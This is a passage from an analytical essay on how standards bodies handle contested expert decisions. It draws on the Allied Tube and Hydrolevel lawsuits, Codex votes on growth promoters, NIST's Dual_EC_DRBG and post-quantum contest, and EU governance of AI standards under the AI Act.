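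The U.S. Supreme Court described what followed in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, met with other steel interests and agreed to pack the meeting. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, at a cost of more than $100,000. One recruit was the wife of a sales director. Group leaders told the recruits where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand gestures to tell them when to vote. None of the recruits spoke. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all the recruits voted, it would have passed by 390 to 164 without them.

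The manufacturer appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel group had circumvented the rules but had not violated them. The manufacturer then sued under competition law. The jury agreed that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and found that it had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. There was scientific reason to worry that the plastic might give off toxic fumes during a fire in a tall building. But the jury also found that Allied had subverted the process, and it awarded $3.8 million in damages, which were tripled under that law.

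Allied argued that the association resembled a legislature. American companies may combine to lobby lawmakers without breaching competition law, even if they use deceptive publicity campaigns. The Supreme Court refused, by seven votes to two, to extend this protection to the association's meeting, because no government had given the association official authority and many of its members stood to gain from excluding a competitor. The majority said that recruiting supporters is normal in an election, but that this doesn't entitle companies to recruit people with an economic interest to set a private standard. Allied had obeyed the association's rules, but the court did not accept this as a defence because the rules had failed to keep interested members from biasing the result.

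The majority's distinction between public debate and argument within the association was close to Robert Post's. Allied could still campaign against plastic conduit in public or lobby legislators without liability under competition law. It could also argue its case within the association, provided that its scientific evidence was accurate. Justice Byron White, dissenting, objected that people who help to write safety codes would now risk being sued. The majority replied that its ruling covered only interested parties who exercise decision-making power, not those who merely try to persuade the association.

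A chair applying Resnick's rules at the meeting would have asked the recruits for their reasons, and few of them had even the technical papers they needed to follow the discussion. Someone would still have had to answer the point about toxic fumes, since an objection can be sound even when the person paying for it has a bad motive. The association eventually approved plastic conduit for buildings under three storeys in the 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. The vote thus delayed the product by three to six years, and nobody at the meeting had examined the one good argument against it.

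Condorcet's theorem does not justify the vote either, because people who raise their hands on a signal contribute at most one independent judgement between them, however many there are.

A company can now get a similar advantage without a busload of recruits. ISO and IEC give each country one vote, but some experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that large technology companies place staff on several national committees at once. One interviewee said these companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. ANSI's limit on the share of seats would do little about this, because the problem is how much time each side can keep putting in.

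### A letter about boiler cut-offs

At the Allied meeting, a crowd overruled a panel of experts. In the earlier case of *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), experts made a ruling that nobody outside their circle saw until it was too late.

The society publishes a code for boilers, and by the mid-1980s 46 American states and all ten Canadian provinces had made it law. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and anti competitive behavior* (2011) explains that a boiler can explode or burn dry if its water runs low, so a clause in the code required a device that would cut off the fuel when the water fell below the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. In 1971 a small company called Hydrolevel won one of McDonnell & Miller's major customers with a cut-off that worked after a short delay.

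John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice-president, was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, worked for an insurance company. A lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the two men met other McDonnell & Miller officers over dinner at a hotel and discussed how to send the society a letter that would look routine and produce an answer they could use against Hydrolevel. The letter asked whether a cut-off could include a time delay, but didn't mention Hydrolevel. The society's staff passed it to Hardin, who drafted the reply without consulting the rest of the subcommittee.

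He replied that with a time delay there was no certainty that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This was true of some devices, but an engineer could have avoided the danger by mounting the cut-off a little higher, so that it acted in time despite the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code, and they had a letter on the society's stationery to support the claim.

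Hydrolevel learned about the letter from a former customer the following year and asked for a correction. The society replied that it had not meant to prohibit time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of the first letter. James, who had become chairman of the subcommittee, stayed out of the subcommittee's discussion but helped draft a crucial sentence of the reply. The Supreme Court held the society liable by six to three, even though its governing body had known nothing of the plan. The majority reasoned that a society that lends its name to its volunteers is best placed to supervise them, and that liability would encourage it to do so.

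Anyone with a boiler, a gauge glass and one of Hydrolevel's devices could have tested whether the device cut off the fuel in time. But customers had no reason to run the test when the country's leading authority on boilers had apparently answered the question. The insiders did most of the damage by choosing what to ask, much as Jasanoff feared. The reply was defensible as an answer to the question asked, but it became misleading once salesmen applied it to a particular product. The society could probably have prevented this by publishing the enquiry and the name of the enquirer's employer before anyone answered it.

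### Two drugs at Codex

Countries that disagree about food have a wider range of motives than the wrongdoers in the two American cases, who each had a product to sell. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the United Nations' food and health agencies run jointly, sets international food standards. These standards matter for trade because World Trade Organization rules presume that a country's food-safety measures are lawful if they follow Codex. A country that wants stricter limits may have to justify them scientifically.

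Ractopamine is a drug that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner. Some countries permit it, and others, including the members of the European Union, ban it. Codex takes scientific advice from a separate panel, the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives, which had concluded that people could safely consume up to one microgram of it a day for each kilogram of body weight. Codex's proposed limits were 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. At those limits, a person weighing 60 kilograms would reach the maximum safe intake by eating 6 kilograms of pork a day, 1.5 kilograms of liver or about 670 grams of kidney.

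The commission's members spent several years trying to agree. An informal group of 11 members met several times to look for a compromise, according to a report reproduced by the University of Reading (2011). The FAO, the UN's food agency, had the scientific advisers examine further residue studies that China submitted. In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote, and the EU asked for a secret ballot. According to the US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), the members voted 92 to 41 to keep the ballots secret, 68 to 64 to hold a vote on the limits, and 69 to 67 to adopt them. Seven members abstained in the final vote (WHO, *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*, 2012).

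Both sides said they were defending science. USDA's *Statement from Agriculture Secretary Vilsack on the Codex Alimentarius Commission's Adoption* (2012) welcomed the result as proof of the "pre-eminent role of science" in food standards. A critic quoted in Food Safety News' *Codex votes 69-67 to advance ractopamine limits for beef and pork* complained that trade was trumping science. The American delegates described the opposition as mostly non-scientific and related to consumers' concerns. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) said the EU's concerns were about safety. The two sides disagreed about what kind of dispute they were having, which is the situation Wynne described.

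The EU did have some scientific support. The Codex advisers had relied on a study of ractopamine's effects on the hearts of six healthy volunteers. They took the highest dose that had no effect, 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, divided it by a safety factor of 50 and rounded the result down to 1 microgram. *Opinion on safety evaluation of ractopamine* (2009), from the EU's food-safety agency, EFSA, concluded that the study couldn't support any safe intake. EFSA's panel didn't think a larger safety factor would help, because there were so many uncertainties that any choice of factor would be more or less arbitrary. The panel also said that a no-effect level drawn from such a study should take account of brief discomfort as well as clinical harm.

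Two expert bodies read the same study and disagreed about whether six people were enough and whether a pounding heart counts as an injury. Because the experts themselves disagreed on these questions of inductive risk, it is inaccurate to say that scientists found the drug safe and politicians ignored them. The EU's members might not have voted for the limits even if the study had included 600 people.

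Codex later came close to running that experiment with zilpaterol, another growth promoter. In 2012 the EU and others opposed even asking the scientific advisers to assess it, arguing that this would waste money because the EU would block consensus anyway. The American delegates replied that nobody should prejudge a decision before the assessment, and the commission put zilpaterol on the list for assessment. By 2023, according to USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023), the commission's chair had consulted about 90 members and found no further concerns about the science. The commission formally reconfirmed that the advisers' assessment was a robust basis for setting limits.

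The commission still couldn't reach consensus on the limits. The United Kingdom proposed a footnote that might have let members refuse them on other grounds, and the EU proposed leaving them one step short of adoption. Neither proposal won general support. Opponents also declined to follow the usual practice of recording their reservations and letting the standard pass. The commission adopted the limits by 88 votes to 49, with 11 abstentions.

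Agreement about the risk assessment had removed hardly any of the opposition. This is much better evidence of a dispute about values than the ractopamine vote, in which the two kinds of objection were mixed. Under Codex's rules, members have no way to pursue an objection to growth promoters as such. When some members cited animal welfare in opposing a milk-production hormone, the Americans replied that the subject was outside Codex's mandate. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees noticed something similar in AI standards bodies, where participants have to express their disagreements on technical grounds. This gives people with a moral objection an incentive to look for a technical one, and their opponents an incentive to treat every technical objection from them as a pretext.

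### A generator with a possible trapdoor

Cryptographers have an advantage over food scientists because they can often prove an objection by breaking the system they object to. Two cases from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) show how much this helps and when it doesn't.

Encryption needs random numbers, because an attacker who can guess the number behind a key can read the messages it protects. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating such numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. Dual_EC_DRBG was far slower than the other three, and cryptographers had already found that its output was slightly biased.

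It relied on two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Computers can easily multiply such a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to start from the result and recover the number. The generator keeps a secret number s. It multiplies Q by s to get a point R, publishes most of R's first coordinate as its random output, and multiplies P by s to get its next secret. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number e for which P = e × Q. Then

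s × P = s × (e × Q) = e × (s × Q) = e × R

An eavesdropper who knows e can therefore reconstruct R from the output, multiply it by e, and obtain the generator's next secret without learning s. They can then predict everything the generator produces. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, but this leaves only about 65,000 possibilities to try.

Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, presented this argument at a conference in August 2007. They found that 32 bytes of output were enough for the attack. They said they weren't accusing anyone of planting a trapdoor, since they couldn't know whether anyone held e. The security writer Bruce Schneier publicised their work that November and advised people not to use the generator.

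NIST kept the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG in its standard. The standard included a procedure for replacing the generator's elliptic-curve points with new ones that nobody could have rigged, but products seeking government validation had to use the original points. In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by its former contractor Edward Snowden, and linked the generator to that effort. NIST then advised against using the generator and removed it from the standard in a revision completed in 2015. That December, the network company Juniper disclosed that somebody had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's version of one of the points, called Q, with another that would let whoever chose it decrypt traffic.

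Anyone with the right training could check the algebra in 2007, and nobody refuted it. But neither outsiders nor NIST's own staff could check where P and Q had come from. Records that NIST later released show that one of its cryptographers asked about the origin of Q before publication and learned that the NSA did not want the subject discussed. An outside review in 2014 concluded that NIST should be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

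NIST could have removed the generator without determining whether anyone held the secret number e. Removing a sound generator would have done little harm, because the standard had three others, all of them faster. Keeping a rigged one could expose a large amount of private traffic. By Ana and Ben's calculation, if keeping a rigged generator was 999 times as bad as removing a sound one, a 0.1% probability that it was rigged would have justified removal. Asking the critics to prove that someone held e meant asking for evidence they could never obtain.

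### An open contest to break new codes

In 2016, NIST invited cryptographers everywhere to propose replacements for the public-key methods that protect most internet traffic, because a large quantum computer could break them. Teams sent in 82 proposals, and NIST accepted 69 as complete. It published each design with its working code, and anyone could attack the designs and post the results on a public mailing list. Attackers broke several entries within weeks.

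Some of the most promising candidates were broken later. In July 2020 NIST chose seven finalists and eight alternates. Three of the finalists were digital signature methods, including Rainbow. In February 2022 IBM researcher Ward Beullens published an attack that recovered a secret key for one of Rainbow's smaller versions in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop.

SIKE, a method for exchanging keys, got further. Its underlying idea dated from 2011, and experts had scrutinized it for years. On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced it to a fourth round of study. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of the Belgian university KU Leuven, published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack used a theorem from 1997 that SIKE's designers had not thought to apply. The designers soon agreed that nobody should use SIKE. In August 2024 NIST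 published its first three post-quantum standards, which included neither Rainbow nor SIKE.

Readers could download the attacks by Beullens and Castryck and run them, so NIST did not have to decide whether either researcher was important enough to hear, represented a concerned interest, or had an ulterior motive. Opening the contest to everyone seems to have made the result more reliable without reducing the expertise behind it.

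In 2023 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, who had helped design some of the contest's entries, argued that NIST had overestimated the security of Kyber-512, the smallest version of the key-exchange method it had chosen. He said NIST had multiplied two amounts of computing work that it should have added. NIST disagreed and said informed people could differ on the question. Nobody had broken Kyber-512, and the two sides were arguing about how to estimate the work required for attacks that no computer could carry out, and ultimately about how much security margin is enough. Bernstein also sued to obtain NIST's records of its dealings with the NSA. After the random-number affair, NIST could hardly have expected everyone to take its word for the extent of the NSA's influence.

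### When everyone can check the refutation

An open procedure and an expert one will usually reach the same result when a challenger can produce evidence that others can test for themselves and everyone has agreed beforehand what would count as failure. A recovered secret key meets both conditions. A committee can also quickly dismiss someone who claims to have broken a cipher but can't produce a key, so the earlier worry about Pettit's approach, that a manufacturer could exhaust a committee by objecting indefinitely, is less of a concern here.

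Finding the attack on SIKE required rare mathematical skill, but it could be confirmed on a computer in an afternoon. This partly answers Estlund's question about how ordinary citizens can identify the people who know, since most citizens can at least rely on many strangers having run the same program instead of trusting a credential. When checking a claim is as hard as making it, as with the dioxin slides, opening the process to more people adds opinions but doesn't settle which of them is right.

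A demonstration can't settle a dispute about values in this way. No experiment on zilpaterol could have made a country that dislikes growth promoters want them in its meat. Contestation is still useful in such disputes, because it forces the majority to give reasons and may lead them to exempt a minority, but it can't produce an answer that everyone has grounds to accept. The committee has to vote, compromise, or pass the decision to somebody with the authority to make it. Voting is reasonable if the right people are voting. Codex gives each member country one vote, which is defensible for a treaty but gives a country of one million people the same weight as a country of one billion.

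Secrecy causes a different problem, because a correct answer may well exist but outsiders can't get at it. Somebody at the NSA presumably knew where the constant Q had come from. When evidence has to stay secret, a few trusted reviewers can sometimes examine it, but the public must then judge the reviewers instead of the evidence. Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by writing a standard that requires constants to be derived from a published phrase by a published recipe, so that anyone can repeat the derivation and confirm that nobody rigged them. NIST could have required this for P and Q without learning any secrets.

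A claim about an AI model's capabilities resembles each of the NIST cases in some way. Someone who believes that a model can do a dangerous task can try to prove it by getting the model to do it, much as Beullens showed that Rainbow could be broken by breaking it, and others with the same access can repeat the demonstration. A claim that the model can't do the task is more like the claim that SIKE was secure, which stood for eleven years. Such a claim about a model becomes more credible as more capable people try and fail to refute it, but one clever method may suddenly overturn it. With biological weapons, publishing a successful demonstration could itself be dangerous, so most people would be as poorly placed to check it as outsiders were to check the origin of Q. Speed also matters, since Roberts and Ziosi report that ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to write, while SIKE was broken 25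 days after its promotion.

### What notorious cases leave out

These cases are a biased sample because of how they became public. The makers of plastic conduit and boiler cut-offs could sue because they had lost sales, which a court can measure. If a committee saves manufacturers money by setting a pipe's pressure limit too low, the residents have no lost profits to claim and may never learn that there was a dispute. Even in *Allied Tube*, the damages covered only the harm the code caused in the marketplace, not the harm that followed when governments made it law.

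Contested votes like those on the growth promoters ractopamine and zilpaterol are unusual at Codex. At the session where members split 69 to 67 over ractopamine, they also adopted more than 270 pesticide limits and more than 150 provisions on food additives. At the 2023 session, they adopted more than 400 further pesticide limits by consensus, as they did every other standard except the one on zilpaterol.

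The quiet decisions may also look more harmonious than they were. Resnick warns that objectors give up or trade their objections away, and either would appear in the minutes as agreement. Roberts and Ziosi were told that delegations from poorer countries often abstain because they can't take part fully. NIST kept the random-number generator for six years after the public warnings and advised against it only after documents leaked. Nobody knows how many similar choices have survived because there was no leak. People retell the story of the post-quantum contest because it went well, which creates the opposite bias.

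Case histories can therefore show that something is possible and how it happens. One packed meeting proves that a committee can follow its own rules and still produce a corrupt result, and one broken finalist proves that an outsider can catch what years of expert review missed. Case histories can't show how often either happens, or whether ANSI's limits on seats prevent more abuse than the IETF's refusal to decide by vote. To find out, researchers would have to draw standards at random and follow every objection from the day somebody raised it. Few standards bodies keep public records good enough for this.

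## Court rulings and membership records in European standard-setting

Anyone tracing objections through the development of a European standard would face the same shortage of records, even though the European Union relies on standards more than most governments do. Since 1985, EU product laws have set general aims, called essential requirements, and left the details to private standards bodies.

The European Commission first asks one or more of three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to produce a standard. If they accept, a committee writes it and the Commission checks it against the law. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. This gives the standard a presumption of conformity, which means inspectors must start by assuming that a product made to it meets the legal requirements it covers. A manufacturer may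 ignore the standard, but must then work out what the law requires and persuade inspectors that its product complies. In a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, points out that following the standard can in practice be the only way to show compliance.

The arrangement is supposed to leave political choices with the legislature. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, gives the example of an EU law on boats that sets maximum noise levels in decibels, so the standards committee only has to work out how to meet and measure them. The AI Act, by contrast, asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Legislators have chosen the aim, as Christiano would want, but left the trade-offs to whoever writes the standard.

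### A cracked building in Dublin

A dispute about crushed stone led the Court of Justice of the European Union to decide for the first time whether a harmonised standard is part of EU law. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin on stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the floors and ceilings. The builder paid for repairs and sued the supplier. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the European standard for such stone. Because the Court of Justice interprets EU law and a private association had written the standard, the court had to decide whether it could answer.

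In October 2016 the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published the reference to it. The Court based this on the Commission's control over the process. CEN had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it under an EU directive, and the directive's essential requirements limited what the standard could contain. The Commission also had to monitor the work in detail, and the standard had no legal effect until the Commission published the reference.

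The Court held that the presumption of conformity did not bind the Irish judges when they decided whether the stone was fit to sell under contract law. It also held that the builder could prove a breach of the standard with tests other than those the standard prescribed. People can therefore challenge a product in court even if it passed the committee's test, though usually only after it has harmed them.

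On this reasoning, a private text can count as law because a public authority controls it. The Commission later seemed to disclaim some of that control. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying in Brussels, asked about AI standards, and the Commission answered that it "is not responsible for the content" the standards bodies produce. The European Ombudsman found this difficult to reconcile with the case law and opened an inquiry.

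In its reply, the European Commission said the quotation was incomplete and accepted that it must monitor the work in detail. Seven of its officials were following the AI committee as observers, and about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But the Commission also described standard-setting as private and market-driven, and said it could not interfere with technical content that complied with the law. That limit is sensible for a method of measuring noise, but harder to apply when the legal requirement is "appropriate" accuracy, because a committee that picks a number is then deciding what the law requires.

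### The right to read a standard

The second ruling dealt with a simpler complaint, that people often had to pay to read rules the Court had called part of EU law, because standards bodies sell their documents. In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four standards, three on toys and one on the nickel released by objects that touch the skin. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, including their copyright, and the EU's lower court upheld the refusal in 2021.

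The Court of Justice reversed that decision in March 2024. It reasoned from *James Elliott* that because these standards are part of EU law, the rule of law requires that people be able to find out what they say. This applies to the people a law protects as well as to those who must obey it. A parent, for example, can't check whether a toy maker has kept to the limit on a chemical without knowing the limit. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

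The court based its ruling on the rules on access to documents held by EU institutions and did not decide whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard. The standards bodies are reasonably worried about losing income, since sales help pay for their work. If that income falls, they may depend more on members who can afford high fees, which would do little good for the public.

*Public.Resource.Org* gives people a way to read a finished standard, but not to see who wrote it or what the writers argued about. The right to see the European Commission's documents is of little use for this, because the Commission may not have those records. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked it for the affiliations of the experts on the AI committee and for one working group's minutes. According to the Commission, its staff replied that they did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents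 showing the affiliations.

Neither ruling decided who must have a seat on a committee, or whether an ordinary citizen can have a standard struck down for being too weak. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a published standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw its legal effect. The resident who thinks the pipe's pressure limit is too low can read the limit, which is the first thing Pettit would ask for, but she can't formally object to it herself and has to persuade a government to do so.

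### Who sits on the AI committee

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. The standards apply to AI systems that the AI Act calls high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education or border control. A separate code of practice covers general-purpose models. Earlier harmonised standards mostly protected health and safety, but the AI standards also have to protect fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination.

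JTC 21 publishes no list of its members, and its rules forbid participants to reveal one another's identity or employer. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, therefore searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee. It also included people whom others had named as members, and a few found through conference profiles and similar pages. Of the 143 people it identified, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

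The group acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership. The Commission told it that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 on the list were members, the true share from companies and consultancies could be between 39% and 68%, depending on who the missing 57 were. *European standardization in flux*, a 2026 article by the political scientists Hennessy and Mügge, cites over 1,000 experts. The larger figure may reflect growth or a broader definition of participation, but with 1,000 members the group's count would barely narrow the range for the true share.

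*Bias baked in* says there is no reason to expect bias in who reports their membership. That seems too confident, because a consultant looking for clients has more reason to advertise a seat on the committee than a civil servant does. The business majority also depends on counting consultants as business, since company employees alone make up only 38% of the list.

However, other evidence also points to industry majorities. Some national standards bodies do publish the membership of their AI committees, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held 30 of the 52 places on the Dutch committee and more than half of those on the French and British ones. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. The Commission acknowledged that most participants in JTC 21 still came from industry. Furendal also says in *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* that over half of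 JTC 21's members represent corporate interests, but this figure matches the LinkedIn count too closely to treat as a separate measurement.

### What a seat is worth

*Bias baked in* claims in its subtitle that "Big Tech" sets its own standards, but the membership count alone can't show this. The paper found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, together about a tenth of the list. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, many of which had only one person on the committee.

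The evidence that large technology companies have more influence than their numbers suggest comes mainly from interviews. One anonymous expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make very similar points, and later realising that they all had the same line manager. An officer on a national committee said that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. A member list wouldn't distinguish those five from members who never open a draft. It also wouldn't show consultants' clients, which they don't have to declare publicly.

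Some of the influence on JTC 21's work comes before the committee meets. More than a third of its projects closely resembled standards from ISO and IEC, where European consumer groups and trade unions have no automatic right to take part. *Bias baked in* found a named editor for seven of those international standards, and six of the seven represented companies.

ISO and IEC had already published a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, and an expert who sat on both committees said that large American companies pushed hard for Europe to use it. Other members objected that it dealt with how an organisation runs itself, whereas the AI Act regulates products. They also objected that it defined risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act means risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under ISO's definition, a company could have weighed harm to the public against its own lost profit.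 In Ana and Ben's calculation, this would change whose losses an assessor counts when judging how bad a miss is.

The objectors largely won. The committee agreed to review the text line by line and depart from the international version where necessary. The Commission also confirmed that 42001 did not match the Act. But the companies' preferred text was still the starting point, and the argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The dispute suggests that a few well-informed objectors can stop a powerful group from getting everything it wants, at least when they can point to a mismatch with the law.

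Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, argue more broadly that the European process lacks public scrutiny and accountability, so companies with money can shape standards in their own interests. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports their view and describes them as experts involved in the work. Their argument is about what the process allows, so it doesn't show how often companies have taken advantage of it.

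The three publications also rest on few interviews. *Bias baked in* draws on interviews with a little over ten people active in standard-setting, and Hennessy and Mügge on ten off-the-record interviews. Galvagna says that her sample was small too, partly because the committee's members are hard to identify. Because the field is small, the three samples may include some of the same people, and Hennessy and Mügge also cite *Bias baked in*. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

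### The case for the committee

The Commission regards industry's majority as "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. This view has considerable merit, because people who build AI systems know which faults are common and which tests a company could run in practice. Davis and Schmidt (2025), who are mostly critical in *Standardised bias?*, agree that standards bodies can supply expertise that lawmakers lack and can update their rules faster than lawmakers can.

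National standards bodies, not company employees, vote on the standard. Each body first agrees a position at home, and the head of its delegation may not depart from it. The EU strengthened the national bodies' role in 2022 by reserving decisions on requested standards for them. The Commission had complained that some multinationals held more votes in ETSI than the bodies representing all interested parties in a country. JTC 21 also works by consensus, so its members are supposed to answer objections before moving on.

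EU law also gives organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment a right to take part in CEN and CENELEC's committees, with public funding but no vote. The Commission says civil society sent clearly more experts to JTC 21 than to committees working on other safety laws. The European consumer body ANEC helped with the quality-management standard from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

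National voting is a weaker safeguard when one company can join several national committees, as Microsoft and Amazon do. Microsoft employees have regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation's leader can't change the national position at the European meeting, but may have had a large part in forming it. The right to take part is also less useful to organisations that have to wait months to see what a committee is discussing. A non-profit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

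The argument from expertise works well only for some questions. Engineers are qualified to say how to measure whether a hiring system makes more mistakes about women than about men, but they have no special authority on how large a difference the law should tolerate. According to Davis and Schmidt, a standards body can either settle such questions itself, arguably without the legitimacy to do so, or look for a consensus that may not exist. The documents on bias that JTC 21 had approved when Davis and Schmidt were writing avoided the issue.

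Committees can also avoid making a value judgement by prescribing a procedure. A standard might require a company to look for bias and record what it did, without setting a limit on how much bias is acceptable. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, admitted that this focus on process makes it harder to enforce an outcome. It also leaves the company to choose the limit, so the committee may only be passing the judgement to the party with the most to gain.

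### Late standards and a later law

The committee missed its August 2025 deadline. Some of those who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large companies had deliberately delayed the work because they preferred international standards. The evidence is inconclusive. The subject was difficult enough to explain a good part of the delay, and a disagreement about the meaning of risk was worth having.

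In October 2025 the two bodies' technical boards adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures. A small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the ordinary working groups saw them again, so fewer people would take part in some of the hardest drafting. The boards said they had consulted the civil-society organisations, but national members in Europe and the United States still raised concerns.

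The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, then postponed the law's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as lifts and medical devices, the duties moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations*, lawmakers cited the late standards as one reason, along with delays in appointing national authorities. Elected representatives made this decision, and enforcing duties that nobody had specified would have been hard on companies. But a private committee's lateness helped to delay a public law by a year or more, and many of the companies with staff on the committee benefit from the delay.

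Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that when standards leave a question open, companies settle it themselves. Suppose a government agency uses AI to look for benefit fraud, and no standard sets an acceptable rate of false accusations. The agency or its supplier will choose a rate and write down its reasons. If people later sue, that document may be the only benchmark the court has. The article compares this with the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare-benefit fraud. A published limit might have exposed the problem earlier, but only if someone had been checking whether the authority stayed within it.

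The first AI Act standard, EN 18286, appeared in the summer of 2026. It covers quality management, the subject of the long argument over ISO/IEC 42001. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission published the reference. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* bulletin of 2 December 2026, a provider that follows the standard can now presume that it meets Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality-management system.

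Article 17 is a small part of what the Commission asked for. In November 2025 JTC 21 had 40 projects and intended 31 of them to become harmonised standards. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) reported in May that the full set was not expected before late 2026. EN 18286 lets a company that follows it presume that its management system is adequate, but not that its data are representative or its AI system accurate enough.

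### The Commission's power to write the rules itself

Under the AI Act, the Commission may adopt common specifications, its own detailed technical rules, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or produce inadequate standards. Following these specifications brings the same presumption of conformity as following the standards. But the July 2026 amendment listed common specifications among the items that were late.

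Yeung and Shaw want the Commission to use this power more often. According to the University of Birmingham, they propose two tracks. Standards bodies would continue to handle compatibility between products and minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would use a more open process to handle subjects that are politically divisive or where the public's interests conflict with the provider's. This resembles Peter's rule of sorting decisions by whether anyone has authority on the answer. But it puts health and safety on the technical track, and the pipe's pressure limit and the dioxin studies both show how much people can disagree about values in that category. Someone would also have to decide which track a standard belongs on, and companies would have good reason to describe the subjects that matter most to them as technical.

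Hennessy and Mügge see a danger in public control itself. Drawing on interviews and more than fifty official documents, they describe how the EU can influence standards bodies, from funding and persuasion to refusing to endorse a finished standard. The EU has gone further than usual in AI. Its officials join working-group discussions, and its own staff assess the standards, rather than the usual outside consultants. Hennessy and Mügge could not establish whether the Commission pressed for the October 2025 measures, but they think that if it did, it came close to taking over the process. They warn that such interference may damage the legitimacy of European standardisation as a whole.

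The worry is partly practical, since experts may stop volunteering if they expect officials to overrule them, and other countries may stop trusting European standards if they look like tools of EU policy. But it is mostly about legitimacy in Abiri's sense, not Estlund's. A standards committee could lose the confidence of its engineers while becoming easier for the public to hold to account. Public control is also hard to treat as an intrusion after *James Elliott*, because the Court relied on that control when it accepted a private text as part of EU law.

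The stronger version of their argument is that Commission officials who press a committee in private add another powerful participant to a process that outsiders already can't see. A published common specification would at least have an identifiable author, whom the European Parliament could question. The Commission would still need people who understand the technology, and many of them work for the same companies.

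The Commission could ask for more openness without taking over the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory has proposed publishing the experts' affiliations and minutes and making consultants name their clients, much as the Commission requires of its own expert groups. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency around the AI standards, though her requests aren't binding (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing affiliations would let the other delegates see when speakers from seven countries work for the same company, and no one would lose a vote or be told what to write.

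## Surveys and experiments on who people think should decide

Whether citizens mind that industry holds a majority on the AI committee is a separate question from whether they should. Some may be content to leave standards to engineers as long as the products work, and others may want a say regardless of the outcome. Political scientists have studied these attitudes by describing hypothetical decisions to thousands of people and varying who makes them.

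### A commission for an underground line

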